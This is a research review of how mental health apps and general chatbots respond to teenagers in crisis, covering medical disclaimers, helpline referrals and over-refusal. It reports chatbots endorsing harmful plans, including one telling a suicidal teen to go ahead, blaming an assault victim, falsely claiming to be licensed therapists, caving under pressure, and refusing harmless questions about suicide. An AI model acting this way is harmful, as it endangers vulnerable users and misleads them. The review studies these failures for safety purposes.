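In a crisis, the three consumer apps either ended the conversation or told the user to seek help without giving a specific number. One repeatedly urged testers to contact a crisis line but never said which. Another gave dangerous information right after a tester disclosed suicidal thoughts. Ending the conversation achieved little, since the user could open a new chat in which the app had no record of the crisis.

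When Wysa detected a possible crisis, it asked the user to choose from several options. If the user said it had misunderstood, the app accepted this and moved on. A clinician would ask again, because people often take back a disclosure out of fear or shame. Wysa also helped testers write a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact. When a tester needed the plan later the same day, the app could not find it.

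Detection was the bigger problem. Common Sense Media calls it "missed breadcrumbs" when a chatbot fails to connect hints that are ambiguous separately but alarming together. Over one conversation, a tester gave Wysa several signs of an eating disorder that clinicians would recognize, and the app celebrated the weight loss. It also treated signs of mania and psychosis as creativity or good spirits. In 2018, Woebot had mishandled a single explicit message. The newer apps handled explicit messages better but still interpreted each one largely on its own.

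When testers simulated crises in the school products Sonar and Alongside, by contrast, a real person called the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Sonar's coach kept texting the young person during the call and told them it was happening. The coach can also decide that calling a parent would be unsafe, which an automatic alert can't do. Alongside's chatbot explained what the school counselor would and would not see, and invited the student to add a message.

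Both alerts to adults worked, at least in simulations. But Alongside's detection was unreliable. It labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", which a busy counselor could easily have missed. Common Sense Media concluded that the AI in the school products made the same kinds of mistakes as the consumer apps, but that the school products had a person in a position to catch them.

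But that person has to be on duty. Sonar reports that 77% of its young users write late at night or early in the morning, and Common Sense Media advises parents to ask schools what happens after hours. Staffing also limits how many people such a service can reach. A Sonar coach handles about 15 active conversations on average, and sometimes 30 or more in a busy hour. Sonar reaches about 25,000 young people, while Wysa reports more than 6 million users.

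Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores during the review, without warning users or referring them elsewhere. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. By contrast, Woebot's maker announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on June 30, and let users download their conversations until then (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025).

Malinsky's CNBC article *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* includes replies from the remaining companies. Responding to the criticism that no peer-reviewed study supports Sonar's service, its chief executive, Drew Barvir, said the company was working with academics on controlled trials. Alongside said it had already implemented the recommendations. Jo Aggarwal, the founder of Wysa, said the company had addressed some of the problems, including the lost safety plans, but objected to the review's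 choice of product. Aggarwal said the free app was a self-help tool for adults and "not a crisis service", and that the review had left out the separate version Wysa provides to schools.

### Does "not intended for minors" settle the matter?

Aggarwal's objection should be taken seriously, because a self-help app cannot do everything a clinic does, and it is better for a company to state those limits than to hide them. Checking ages can also reduce privacy. Wysa protects privacy by requiring no login, which Common Sense Media acknowledges could be a strength. For *Can your phone be your therapist?* (2019), Kretzschmar, Tyroll and colleagues held discussions with an English student advisory group aged 14 to 18, who assessed Woebot, Wysa and a third chatbot. The students wanted chatbots to be open about their limits and who they were for.

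Wysa's age guidance is unclear. Its terms of service allow users aged 13 and over, while Apple's App Store rated the app suitable for ages 9 and over at the time of the review. Moylan and Doherty had earlier found three different limits: a recommendation for adults, a website that allowed 13-year-olds with a parent's permission, and an App Store rating of 4 and over. A company can't rely on its app being intended only for adults if its terms admit teenagers.

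Even a consistent notice helps only if it changes who uses the app or how the app treats them. Wysa never asked users their age, so it could not turn away a 13-year-old or respond to one differently. An age question is a weak barrier because children can lie, but it would at least let the app adapt to those who answer honestly. Woebot's over-18 check in 2018 was a step in this direction, although by 2025 the app included content written for teenagers.

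The notice answers some of the criticism. An app that really was for adults would have no duty to write at a child's reading level or suggest talking to a parent. Wysa's romantic messages to a 13-year-old test persona would also be less troubling if sent to an adult, though still strange for a mental health app.

Most of the crisis findings apply at any age, so calling the product an adult app does not fix these failures. A 40-year-old who takes back a statement about suicide also needs a follow-up question, and an adult's safety plan is just as useless if the app loses it.

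The claim that Wysa is not a crisis service has a similar weakness. People in a crisis tell whatever app they are already using, not one they chose in advance for that purpose. For this reason, Common Sense Media tested crisis scenarios despite such disclaimers. Wysa evidently expects these disclosures too, because it built a crisis pathway and a safety plan for them. Vilaza and McCashin argue that terms excluding crises are not enough and that companies should also explain what happens when one occurs. An app that can't manage a crisis itself should at least recognize a plain disclosure, give a working number for a suitable service and keep that number on the screen.

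## The medical disclaimer: its decline in general chatbots and what experiments say it does

A user in trouble is unlikely to see an age limit or a line about emergencies in an app's terms of service. General assistants used to include a warning in their answers. In one test, four out of five answers about mental health from an early OpenAI model included a statement that it was an AI or not a doctor. Fewer than one in a hundred medical answers from models released in 2025 contained such a statement.

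### Five hundred questions, three times each

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people type into search engines, with 100 in each of five categories. They drew on Google's search suggestions, the symptom checkers of WebMD and the Mayo Clinic, and drug information sites, and a physician reviewed the list. Between late February and mid-April 2025, they sent every question three times to models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek had released since 2022.

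The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional. They used software to search for variations on phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and also reviewed answers by hand. The average disclaimer rate was 26.3% for models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

| Question category | GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model | All models, 2022–2025 |
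|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test and laboratory results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Use of the disclaimer has always varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included it in most answers to mental health questions but almost never in answers about drug interactions, where a mistake can cause direct physical harm.

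By 2025, medical disclaimers had disappeared from chatbots' answers to emergency questions, with none in 1,200 answers. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on any topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for symptoms, and Gemini 2.0 Flash only for symptoms and mental health. The emergency answers may still have given the right advice. An answer that immediately told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance counted as having no disclaimer if it didn't mention that it came from an AI.

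Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to only four yearly averages and found that the disclaimer rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year. Two of those averages depend heavily on a single model. The 2022 average is GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and mental health questions produced about three-fifths of its disclaimers. Without those questions, its rate would have been 12.7%. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers. If the nine models listed for that year count equally, the other eight averaged just over 1%.

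So the steady yearly decline is partly due to which models were sampled. Most new models had already lost the disclaimer by 2024. The overall decline is still clear for the models tested, since the rate falls from 12.4% to 0.97% even without 2022.

Teenagers also send chatbots photographs, such as a picture of a rash. The same researchers tested 500 skin images, 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays, and they report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 26.0% of skin images, 26.9% of mammograms and 68.8% of X-rays, and averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%. The decline for images is probably real but much smaller than reported.

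Models that interpreted the images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model is no substitute for a clinician. The correlation doesn't show that greater accuracy caused the decline, though, since newer models tend to be more accurate and may give fewer disclaimers for other reasons.

### "See your doctor" did not count

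The study's most important choice was not to count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that such advice does not explicitly state the model's limits. The distinction is fair, since a chatbot can confidently give a wrong diagnosis and recommend an appointment without warning users that its answer may be unreliable. As a result, the 0.97% figure leaves out answers whose only caution was advice to see a doctor.

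For teenagers, neither "see your doctor" nor "I'm not a doctor" fully replaces the other. A 15-year-old may be unable to see a doctor unless a parent arranges it, so the first can be hard to follow on subjects they have kept from their parents. The second requires less of them but doesn't tell them where to get help.

The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, which programmers use to build a model into other software. This kind of test would miss any notice that the public website or app adds. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, quote the notice that ChatGPT displayed in January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The notice doesn't mention medicine, and it stays the same whatever the user asks about, including an overdose.

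None of the 500 questions was written in a teenager's voice, and each was a single message with no earlier conversation. The study therefore can't show whether a model becomes more careful after a user mentions being 14, or less careful after an hour of friendly talk. The years in the results are the models' release years. Sharma and colleagues tested every model in 2025, so they did not observe what ChatGPT users saw in 2022.

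### Two measurements from 2026

A broader definition that also counts referrals gives almost the opposite result. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025 on 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. They rated the 908 answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer or referral up to urgent advice to see a professional. In 97% of answers, the model advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

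The contrast was clearest in Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in Sharma's test but included an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers in this one.

The referrals also varied with the seriousness of the problem. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions, only 4 lacked an explicit referral. Of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions, 15 told the patient to seek help urgently. A general disclaimer, by contrast, is the same for a mild rash and a suspected heart attack. However, Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was correct, and GPT-4o rated all the answers, including its own. Their scale recorded only the strongest element in each answer, so a statement that the model was not a doctor was not counted if the answer also included a referral.

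Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted the two separately, on a much larger scale and with current models. They wrote 19 short cases, most describing a mental health condition such as depression, anorexia or panic disorder. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a loved one, or a person described themselves. The researchers paired each version with five questions about treatment and sent every combination three times to each of 41 models, which produced 35,055 answers.

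Of all the answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. Among answers to caregivers and patients, 95% recommended a professional and 14% contained a disclaimer, compared with 66% and 6% of answers to clinicians. Answers to questions about medication had the highest disclaimer rate, at 21%.

The averages conceal an enormous spread. These are the rates for some of the models when the user described their own problem:

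| Model | Recommended a professional | Gave a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers. But there was no clear pattern by company or generation, which weakens the case for a steady decline. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma's test, while its successor Grok 4.3 gave one in 56% of answers to patients in this one, so companies can evidently bring the disclaimer back, intentionally or not.

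Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, with very different results. It gave a disclaimer for 80.7% of mental health questions in Sharma's test but only 12% of patients' questions and 24% of caregivers' in the test by Flathers and colleagues. The questions differed, since one set came from search engines and the other consisted of short case descriptions followed by a request for treatment advice. The studies also detected disclaimers differently, with Flathers and colleagues using a language model that agreed with human coders about disclaimers 92% of the time. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the tests. Disclaimer rates depend so much on the question that the difference between 0.97% in 2025 and 11% in 2026 can't be read as a recovery.

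The 85% figure for recommending professional help is also uncertain. In a sample of answers, the judge found such a recommendation in 85%, while human coders found one in 74% and often disagreed among themselves about what counted.

Flathers and colleagues again tested models through developer interfaces with single messages. Several of their cases are clearly about adults, since they mention spouses and jobs. We still don't know how the same models would answer a teenager with the same symptoms.

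### Why did companies drop it?

No company seems to have explained the change publicly. Sharma and colleagues could not trace it to particular design decisions, because the companies do not publish how their safety features work.

Outsiders have suggested a commercial motive. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* (2025), the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argued that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the product more. Pataranutaporn also objected to leaving users to judge the answers, since this frees the company from an obligation to get them right. A commercial motive is plausible, but the disclaimer counts can't confirm it. Users may instead have found the disclaimers tiresome, and developers may have trained the models to omit them along with other boilerplate.

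The closest thing to a company position appeared in an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on chatbots' answers to medical questions. Anthropic said that Claude is trained to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask such questions. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

Flathers and colleagues' figures fit that statement only on a generous reading. The nine Claude models in their study gave an explicit disclaimer in at most 5% of answers to patients. They recommended a professional in 86% to 99% of answers, which is arguably a way of acknowledging limits, but Sharma and colleagues chose not to count such recommendations.

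### What people do after hearing a disclaimer

The decline matters only if disclaimers had an effect. The most encouraging evidence that they did comes from an experiment with voice assistants that predates general assistants like ChatGPT. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 adults ask four simulated assistants questions about medication, such as which painkiller to take for a headache while on a blood thinner.

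A researcher controlled the four assistants. All the advice came from an earlier study of Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant, and clinicians had judged it harmful for a person in the situation described. Each assistant repeated the question before answering, either correctly or in a garbled form, and two of the four ended by saying that the information did not replace a doctor's advice. Every participant heard all four combinations of repetition and disclaimer in random order and then said what they would do.

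After a one-sentence disclaimer, participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases (30%), compared with 4 of 64 (6%) without one.

It still left 45 of the 64 cases in which people heard the disclaimer and chose something else. Across the whole experiment, participants chose to follow the harmful advice 42% of the time. The repeated question significantly affected that choice. Participants followed the advice 33 times after a correct repetition and 21 times after a garbled one, apparently because the garbling revealed that the assistant had misunderstood. A correct repetition made bad advice more convincing.

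Participants said what they intended to do about an imaginary medical problem, in a laboratory or on a video call. A spoken disclaimer is also harder to skip than a written one.

Only one of the experiments on disclaimers and labels described here recorded people's behavior. Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and melanoma. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had generated or edited the post. Each post linked to more information, and the label made no detectable difference to how often people clicked the link.

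This is weak evidence against labels, because participants clicked an average of only 0.31 times out of a possible four, which left little room for a label to reduce clicks. An AI label also differs from a medical disclaimer because it shows where the text came from but includes no advice to see a professional.

### What people believe

Disclaimers mostly have small effects on trust. Greussing and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen between a user and a fictional chatbot. Half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would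 matter.

People's existing attitude toward chatbots mattered far more than the warning. Fifty-five percent of participants failed the check on the warning, which asked whether they recalled being told about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them did not substantially change the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Greussing and colleagues suspect the warning may have been too generic, much like the real one on ChatGPT.

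The result is harder to interpret because everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was correct, so participants who still believed it after reading the warning were not making a mistake. An ideal disclaimer would make people doubt wrong answers without making them doubt correct ones, and an experiment needs both kinds of answer to test for that. Bickmore and colleagues used only harmful advice, so their study could not test whether a disclaimer makes people doubt correct answers.

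Labels that name the source have a clearer effect. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 US adults that advice to a fictional patient came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In two scenarios, one about diet and one about chest pain, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

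The gap shrank when participants were asked whether the patient should take the advice. On a four-point scale, the averages were 3.36 for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered more than who gave it, so a label is unlikely to stop people from accepting a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

Even these modest effects may overstate what a label does in practice. Landrum and colleagues excluded everyone who could not correctly say where the advice came from, so their results describe people who had noticed the label. In the German experiment, more than half of the participants could not correctly say where the advice came from, but the researchers kept them in.

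Long and colleagues found that the AI label lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and that people who saw it did worse on a short quiz about the content. The abstract reports a 17% loss of information, but the statistical model implies 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Since participants got about 79% of answers right, the drop is nearer three percentage points. The loss was small, but the information was accurate and came from a reliable source.

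*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is a much smaller survey experiment by a high school student in California. Fifty-two people rated short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. This measure looks doubtful, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 for a banner at the top. The written comments are more useful. Some participants trusted the AI more because they took the disclaimer as a sign that it was honest about its limits.

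### Should chatbots bring it back?

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They argue that language models convey false authority because they write in the same assured tone whether they are right or wrong, and readers without medical training have few other ways to tell which. Young users are especially vulnerable because they have less experience of illness to check an answer against.

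Several people in Bickmore's interviews described the disclaimer working as intended. One took it as a reminder to do more research and perhaps consult a doctor, and another as advice to get more information if things became serious. Of the 32 participants, 17 preferred an assistant that gave a disclaimer.

Others in the same interviews objected to the disclaimer. One said it stated the obvious, and another called it a way for the company to cover itself. Some said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time, which is a problem for the proposal to put one in every answer. No experiment here followed people through weeks of repeated disclaimers, so although the effect found by Bickmore and colleagues would probably wear off, we don't know how quickly.

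The suspicion that disclaimers protect the company is also partly justified, because a company that has warned users can more easily blame them for believing a bad answer. This is a reason not to accept a disclaimer as a substitute for accurate answers, but a disclaimer that protects the company can still help users.

A more serious objection is that a disclaimer may end a conversation that should continue. One of Bickmore's participants wondered why they were wasting time with the assistant when they should go to a real professional. That is a good outcome for an adult with a doctor, but a teenager who has told nobody else, like most young users in McBain and colleagues' survey, may close the app and tell no one. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Following the disclaimer with a realistic next step might prevent it.

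Reis and colleagues warn that sending too many people to a doctor out of caution could burden health services without guiding patients to the right care, but they still regard a generic disclaimer or referral as the minimum standard.

On this evidence, restoring the old boilerplate to every answer would probably achieve little. A short statement of what the chatbot can't know in the particular case, such as whether a lump has changed or what else the user is taking, might work better in answers where a mistake would be dangerous. Medication questions are the obvious place to start, because they had the lowest disclaimer rate in Sharma's test. Greussing and colleagues call for research on more specific warnings, and a chatbot company could easily test these by randomly varying the wording. It would have to measure whether users sought care, not just whether they trusted the chatbot less.

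### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers have paid more attention to the not-human notice, which is meant to keep users from becoming attached to a chatbot, than to the medical disclaimer. New York and California now require some chatbots to repeat the not-human notice.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, challenged requirements that chatbots remind users they are talking to software. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) summarizes their argument. According to several studies, people in relationships with chatbots know that the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because software won't judge them or spread their secrets at school. Since confiding tends to increase closeness,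 reminders meant to weaken attachment could strengthen it.

Second, they claim that reminders can hurt users. Some people who get emotional support from a chatbot are also saddened that it isn't a person. If someone feels that a chatbot is their only support, being reminded that it isn't human may make them feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

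The claim that reminders are unlikely to help is better supported than the claim that they harm. If users already know that the chatbot is software, reminding them gives them no new information, and a law that relies on reminders will probably do less than intended. The claim of harm is a reasonable inference from how lonely users describe their feelings, but no experiment has yet compared isolated users who received reminders with similar users who did not. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders but want research on when to send them and when to pause them. They expect less harm in conversations that are not emotionally intense.

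This research includes almost no minors. Bickmore and colleagues required participants to be at least 21. The German study and both large American studies recruited adults. Todkar reports only that the most common age groups were 18 to 24 and 25 to 34.

The exception is *I am here for you* (2025), which asked early adolescents and their parents to compare two styles of chatbot response to an everyday problem with a peer. The chatbot was warm and relational in one style and open about being an AI without feelings in the other. The adolescents found the relational chatbot more likable, more trustworthy and emotionally closer, and they favored it more than their parents did. But they rated the two styles about equally helpful.

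That last result is encouraging because it suggests a chatbot can be frank about what it is without seeming less useful to a young person. Several adolescents said they appreciated the honesty. However, the study measured opinions about a mild problem and didn't follow anyone who depended on a chatbot. The chatbot was also frank throughout the conversation, which may feel quite different from a notice that interrupts a distressed teenager at a fixed interval.

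## Twenty-five consumer chatbots tested with teenage emergencies

A developer can show every user a notice, but a helpline referral depends on the chatbot recognizing that a user is in danger. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular chatbots recognized an emergency and told a simulated teenager where to get help. General assistants named a specific resource in 22 of 30 conversations, and companion chatbots in 5 of 45.

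### Three emergencies, 75 conversations

The researchers chose 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. They left out pornographic chatbots and those built for mental health. The assistants had a median of about 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the companions.

One researcher posed as three teenagers adapted from medical education cases: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance use problem. The researcher had one conversation with each chatbot as each teenager, using standard prompts. Two pediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had written the replies, rated the transcripts separately and then resolved their disagreements.

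| Pediatricians' rating | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for empathy | 28 (93%) | 19 (42%) |
| Top score for being understandable | 29 (97%) | 32 (71%) |
| Top score for clinical appropriateness | 25 (83%) | 10 (22%) |
| Recognized the need for more care | 27 (90%) | 18 (40%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 22 (73%) | 5 (11%) |

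Companion chatbots scored worse even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. Ratings were similar for all three emergencies, so the problem was not limited to suicide. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes some of the worst replies. In one, a chatbot told the suicidal teenager to go ahead. In another, a chatbot suggested that the assault victim's own actions had attracted the assault.

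Brewster told Science News that it was hard to generalize about quality because the study had not compared the chatbots with clinicians. The statistical analysis also treated the 75 conversations as independent, although each chatbot supplied three of them, so the results are less certain than they look. But this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 73% to 11%.

### Failing to detect and failing to refer

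A chatbot can leave a teenager without a referral because it missed the emergency, or because it recognized the emergency but named no service. The published counts roughly separate these two failures. If chatbots made referrals only when they recognized the need for more care, assistants gave a referral in 22 of the 27 conversations where they recognized that need (81%), and companions did so in 5 of 18 (28%).

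On the same assumption, 40 companion conversations ended without a referral. In 27 of them the chatbot missed the need for more care, and in the other 13 it recognized the need but named no resource. The assistants failed to refer in 8 conversations. They missed the need in 3 of these and recognized it but named no resource in the other 5.

The assumption might be wrong, since a chatbot could give a helpline number without showing that it had understood the problem. But the assistants failed to recognize the need in only three conversations, so at least 19 of their 22 referrals came from the 27 recognized cases, a rate of at least 70%. The companions' 28% is the highest rate the counts allow, so they gave referrals less often in recognized cases whether or not the assumption holds.

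Better crisis detection alone would probably not have raised the companions' overall referral rate to the assistants' 73%. If the companions had recognized emergencies as often as the assistants but still made referrals in only 28% of those cases, their overall rate would have risen from 11% to 25%. If they had kept their existing detection rate but made referrals as often as the assistants once they recognized an emergency, it would have been 33%. They needed to improve at both steps to match the assistants.

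One likely reason is that a companion chatbot breaks character when it gives a crisis number. A company that wants users to keep talking also has little commercial reason to send them elsewhere. Zuromski and colleagues also suspect that designing a chatbot for engagement conflicts with the limits a crisis requires. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025), raters saw an especially bad example when Replika recommended a paid subscription immediately after a user shared suicidal thoughts.

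### Age checks and self-harm policies

The companions were also less likely to have a published policy on self-harm content (7 of 15, compared with all ten assistants). But the assistants still failed to give a referral in more than a quarter of conversations, so having a policy did not guarantee a good crisis response.

Only 9 of the 25 chatbots had a standard way of checking age, and Brewster and colleagues counted asking for a date of birth as a check. Nine of the 15 companion chatbots set a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 checked ages, so at least four companions meant for adults had no age check.

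A chatbot that asks about age may still ignore an age the user gives later. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten chatbots, four of which asked users to confirm that they were at least 18. All four then readily offered therapy to a user who claimed to be 14, 15 or 16.

### When a teenager asks for approval

Clark was mainly concerned about distressed teenagers who may not ask for help but instead want the chatbot to approve a plan. Posing as three teenagers with serious problems, Clark put six harmful or unwise plans to each of the ten chatbots. The chatbots included companions, role-playing characters, apps marketed for emotional support, and general assistants told to act as therapists.

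| The teenager's plan | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stay in the bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of high school during a manic episode | 4 |
| Join AI friends "in eternity", a euphemism for suicide | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher at age 14 | 3 |
| Take a knife to school for protection | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports 19 endorsements out of a possible 60 (32%), although both of the paper's tables add up to 20. Four chatbots endorsed at least half the plans, and none opposed every plan.

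Almost half of the endorsements were for the girl's plan to spend a month in her bedroom. This was the least clear-cut case, because she had said that her urges to harm herself eased when she was alone, which a chatbot could have taken as a reason to agree. But she was depressed and had stopped both her medication and her therapy, so a competent clinician would hardly have called the plan "mature" or "bold", as some chatbots did. The chatbots endorsed the other plans in 11 of the remaining 50 cases (22%).

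The chatbots were good at opposing plans that involved an obvious danger, such as a drug or a weapon. They did worse when the danger came from the teenager's circumstances or from a phrase with a second meaning. Six of the ten also failed to suggest that the 14-year-old tell an adult about the teacher. Some raised concerns at first but gave in when Clark pressed them.

Three of the chatbots introduced themselves as licensed therapists, which is the opposite of a medical disclaimer. Clark selected the chatbots, played the teenagers and praised the chatbots for being helpful, so the 32% is how often these ten endorsed bad ideas in a demanding test, not an estimate for chatbots in general.

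### Helplines in the wrong country

A prompt referral doesn't help if the helpline number is wrong. *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbots with a series of messages indicating increasing suicide risk, based on a standard clinical scale. None met the original criteria for an adequate response. Under looser criteria, 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate.

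According to Scienceline, 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave a number for a different country. Pichowicz explained in Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* that many apps listed US numbers if the user had not given a location. Only slightly more than half of the apps gave the correct local number after the user named a country.

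The same reply could therefore pass a test in Boston and fail in Wrocław, where Pichowicz and colleagues work. Brewster's 73% for assistants may be too high for teenagers outside the United States. American users can also get bad hotline numbers. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions* describes a study in which ChatGPT consistently gave an older one instead of 988.

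This is one of the easier failures to fix, because matching a helpline to a country doesn't require any clinical judgment.

### Why long conversations are harder

A teenager may talk to a chatbot for an hour before mentioning what is wrong. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) compared chatbots' replies to single, explicit messages with their replies in longer conversations where warning signs appeared gradually. Testers and Stanford psychiatrists used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, with teen accounts and parental controls where these existed.

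All four had become much better at handling direct statements about suicide and self-harm. They generally gave crisis resources and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. But the safeguards weakened in longer conversations.

The clearest contrast was between two of ChatGPT's responses. When a tester said outright that they were harming themselves, it referred them to two crisis services and urged them to tell an adult. When the tester hinted at self-harm in a longer conversation and asked for help hiding the scars from a swim team, it recommended products from a pharmacy.

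The other failures followed a similar pattern. Meta AI recognized a possible eating disorder, then dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and resisting attempts to play them down, but it also tended to look for a physical illness first. Common Sense Media gave no failure rates, as in its 2026 review of apps, so the report can't show how much worse the chatbots performed in long conversations.

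Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured the effect more precisely. They inserted 400 statements, some of which showed suicidal thoughts, at different points in eight long transcripts, five of them from psychotherapy. They then asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to identify the statements that showed suicidal thoughts.

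The answers were scored with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses real cases or raises false alarms. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the beginning and after 200 turns of conversation, while scores fell in every family of models. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

Both the length and the content of the earlier conversation contributed to the decline. Repeating the instructions reversed most of it in the therapy transcripts. That is encouraging, but the models only had to label a statement, whereas a chatbot helping with homework or skin care has to notice the risk without being asked.

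### How the companies replied

*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that two companies objected to Common Sense Media's findings. Meta said the testing took place before important safety updates and that its chatbots were trained to direct teenagers to expert help. OpenAI said the assessment did not reflect all its safeguards, including local crisis lines, reminders to take a break and notifications to parents. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Klein.

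Becker's Behavioral Health's *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests* summarizes the replies all four companies gave to The Wall Street Journal. Some said the tests predated key updates, and others said their products were not designed for minors or now had age-based protections.

OpenAI had a point, since Common Sense Media acknowledged that it had not evaluated parental notifications. But those notifications depend on the chatbot detecting a crisis, and in the conversation about hiding scars, ChatGPT responded as if the problem were cosmetic.

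### Refusing too much

A chatbot can also fail by being too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" They also cite a study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice. A student writing an essay or worrying about a friend needs an answer, and a refusal may suggest that the subject is too shameful to discuss.

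Chatbots in the study PsyPost describes often combined a refusal with general advice to call a hotline or speak to a friend or professional. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and co-author of the study, said in The Standard that cautious lawyers might want a chatbot to refuse every question containing the word suicide, but "that's not what we want".

Most of the therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* thought chatbots should refuse to discuss subjects such as abuse and suicidal thoughts. In its press release, Common Sense Media (2025) asked companies to address the weaknesses in their chatbots' mental health support or disable it for teenagers.

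*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, found reports of inadequate crisis detection in 21 of them. But it also cites research in which safeguards harmed users by ending conversations at critical moments. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and still talk with the user about why they made it.

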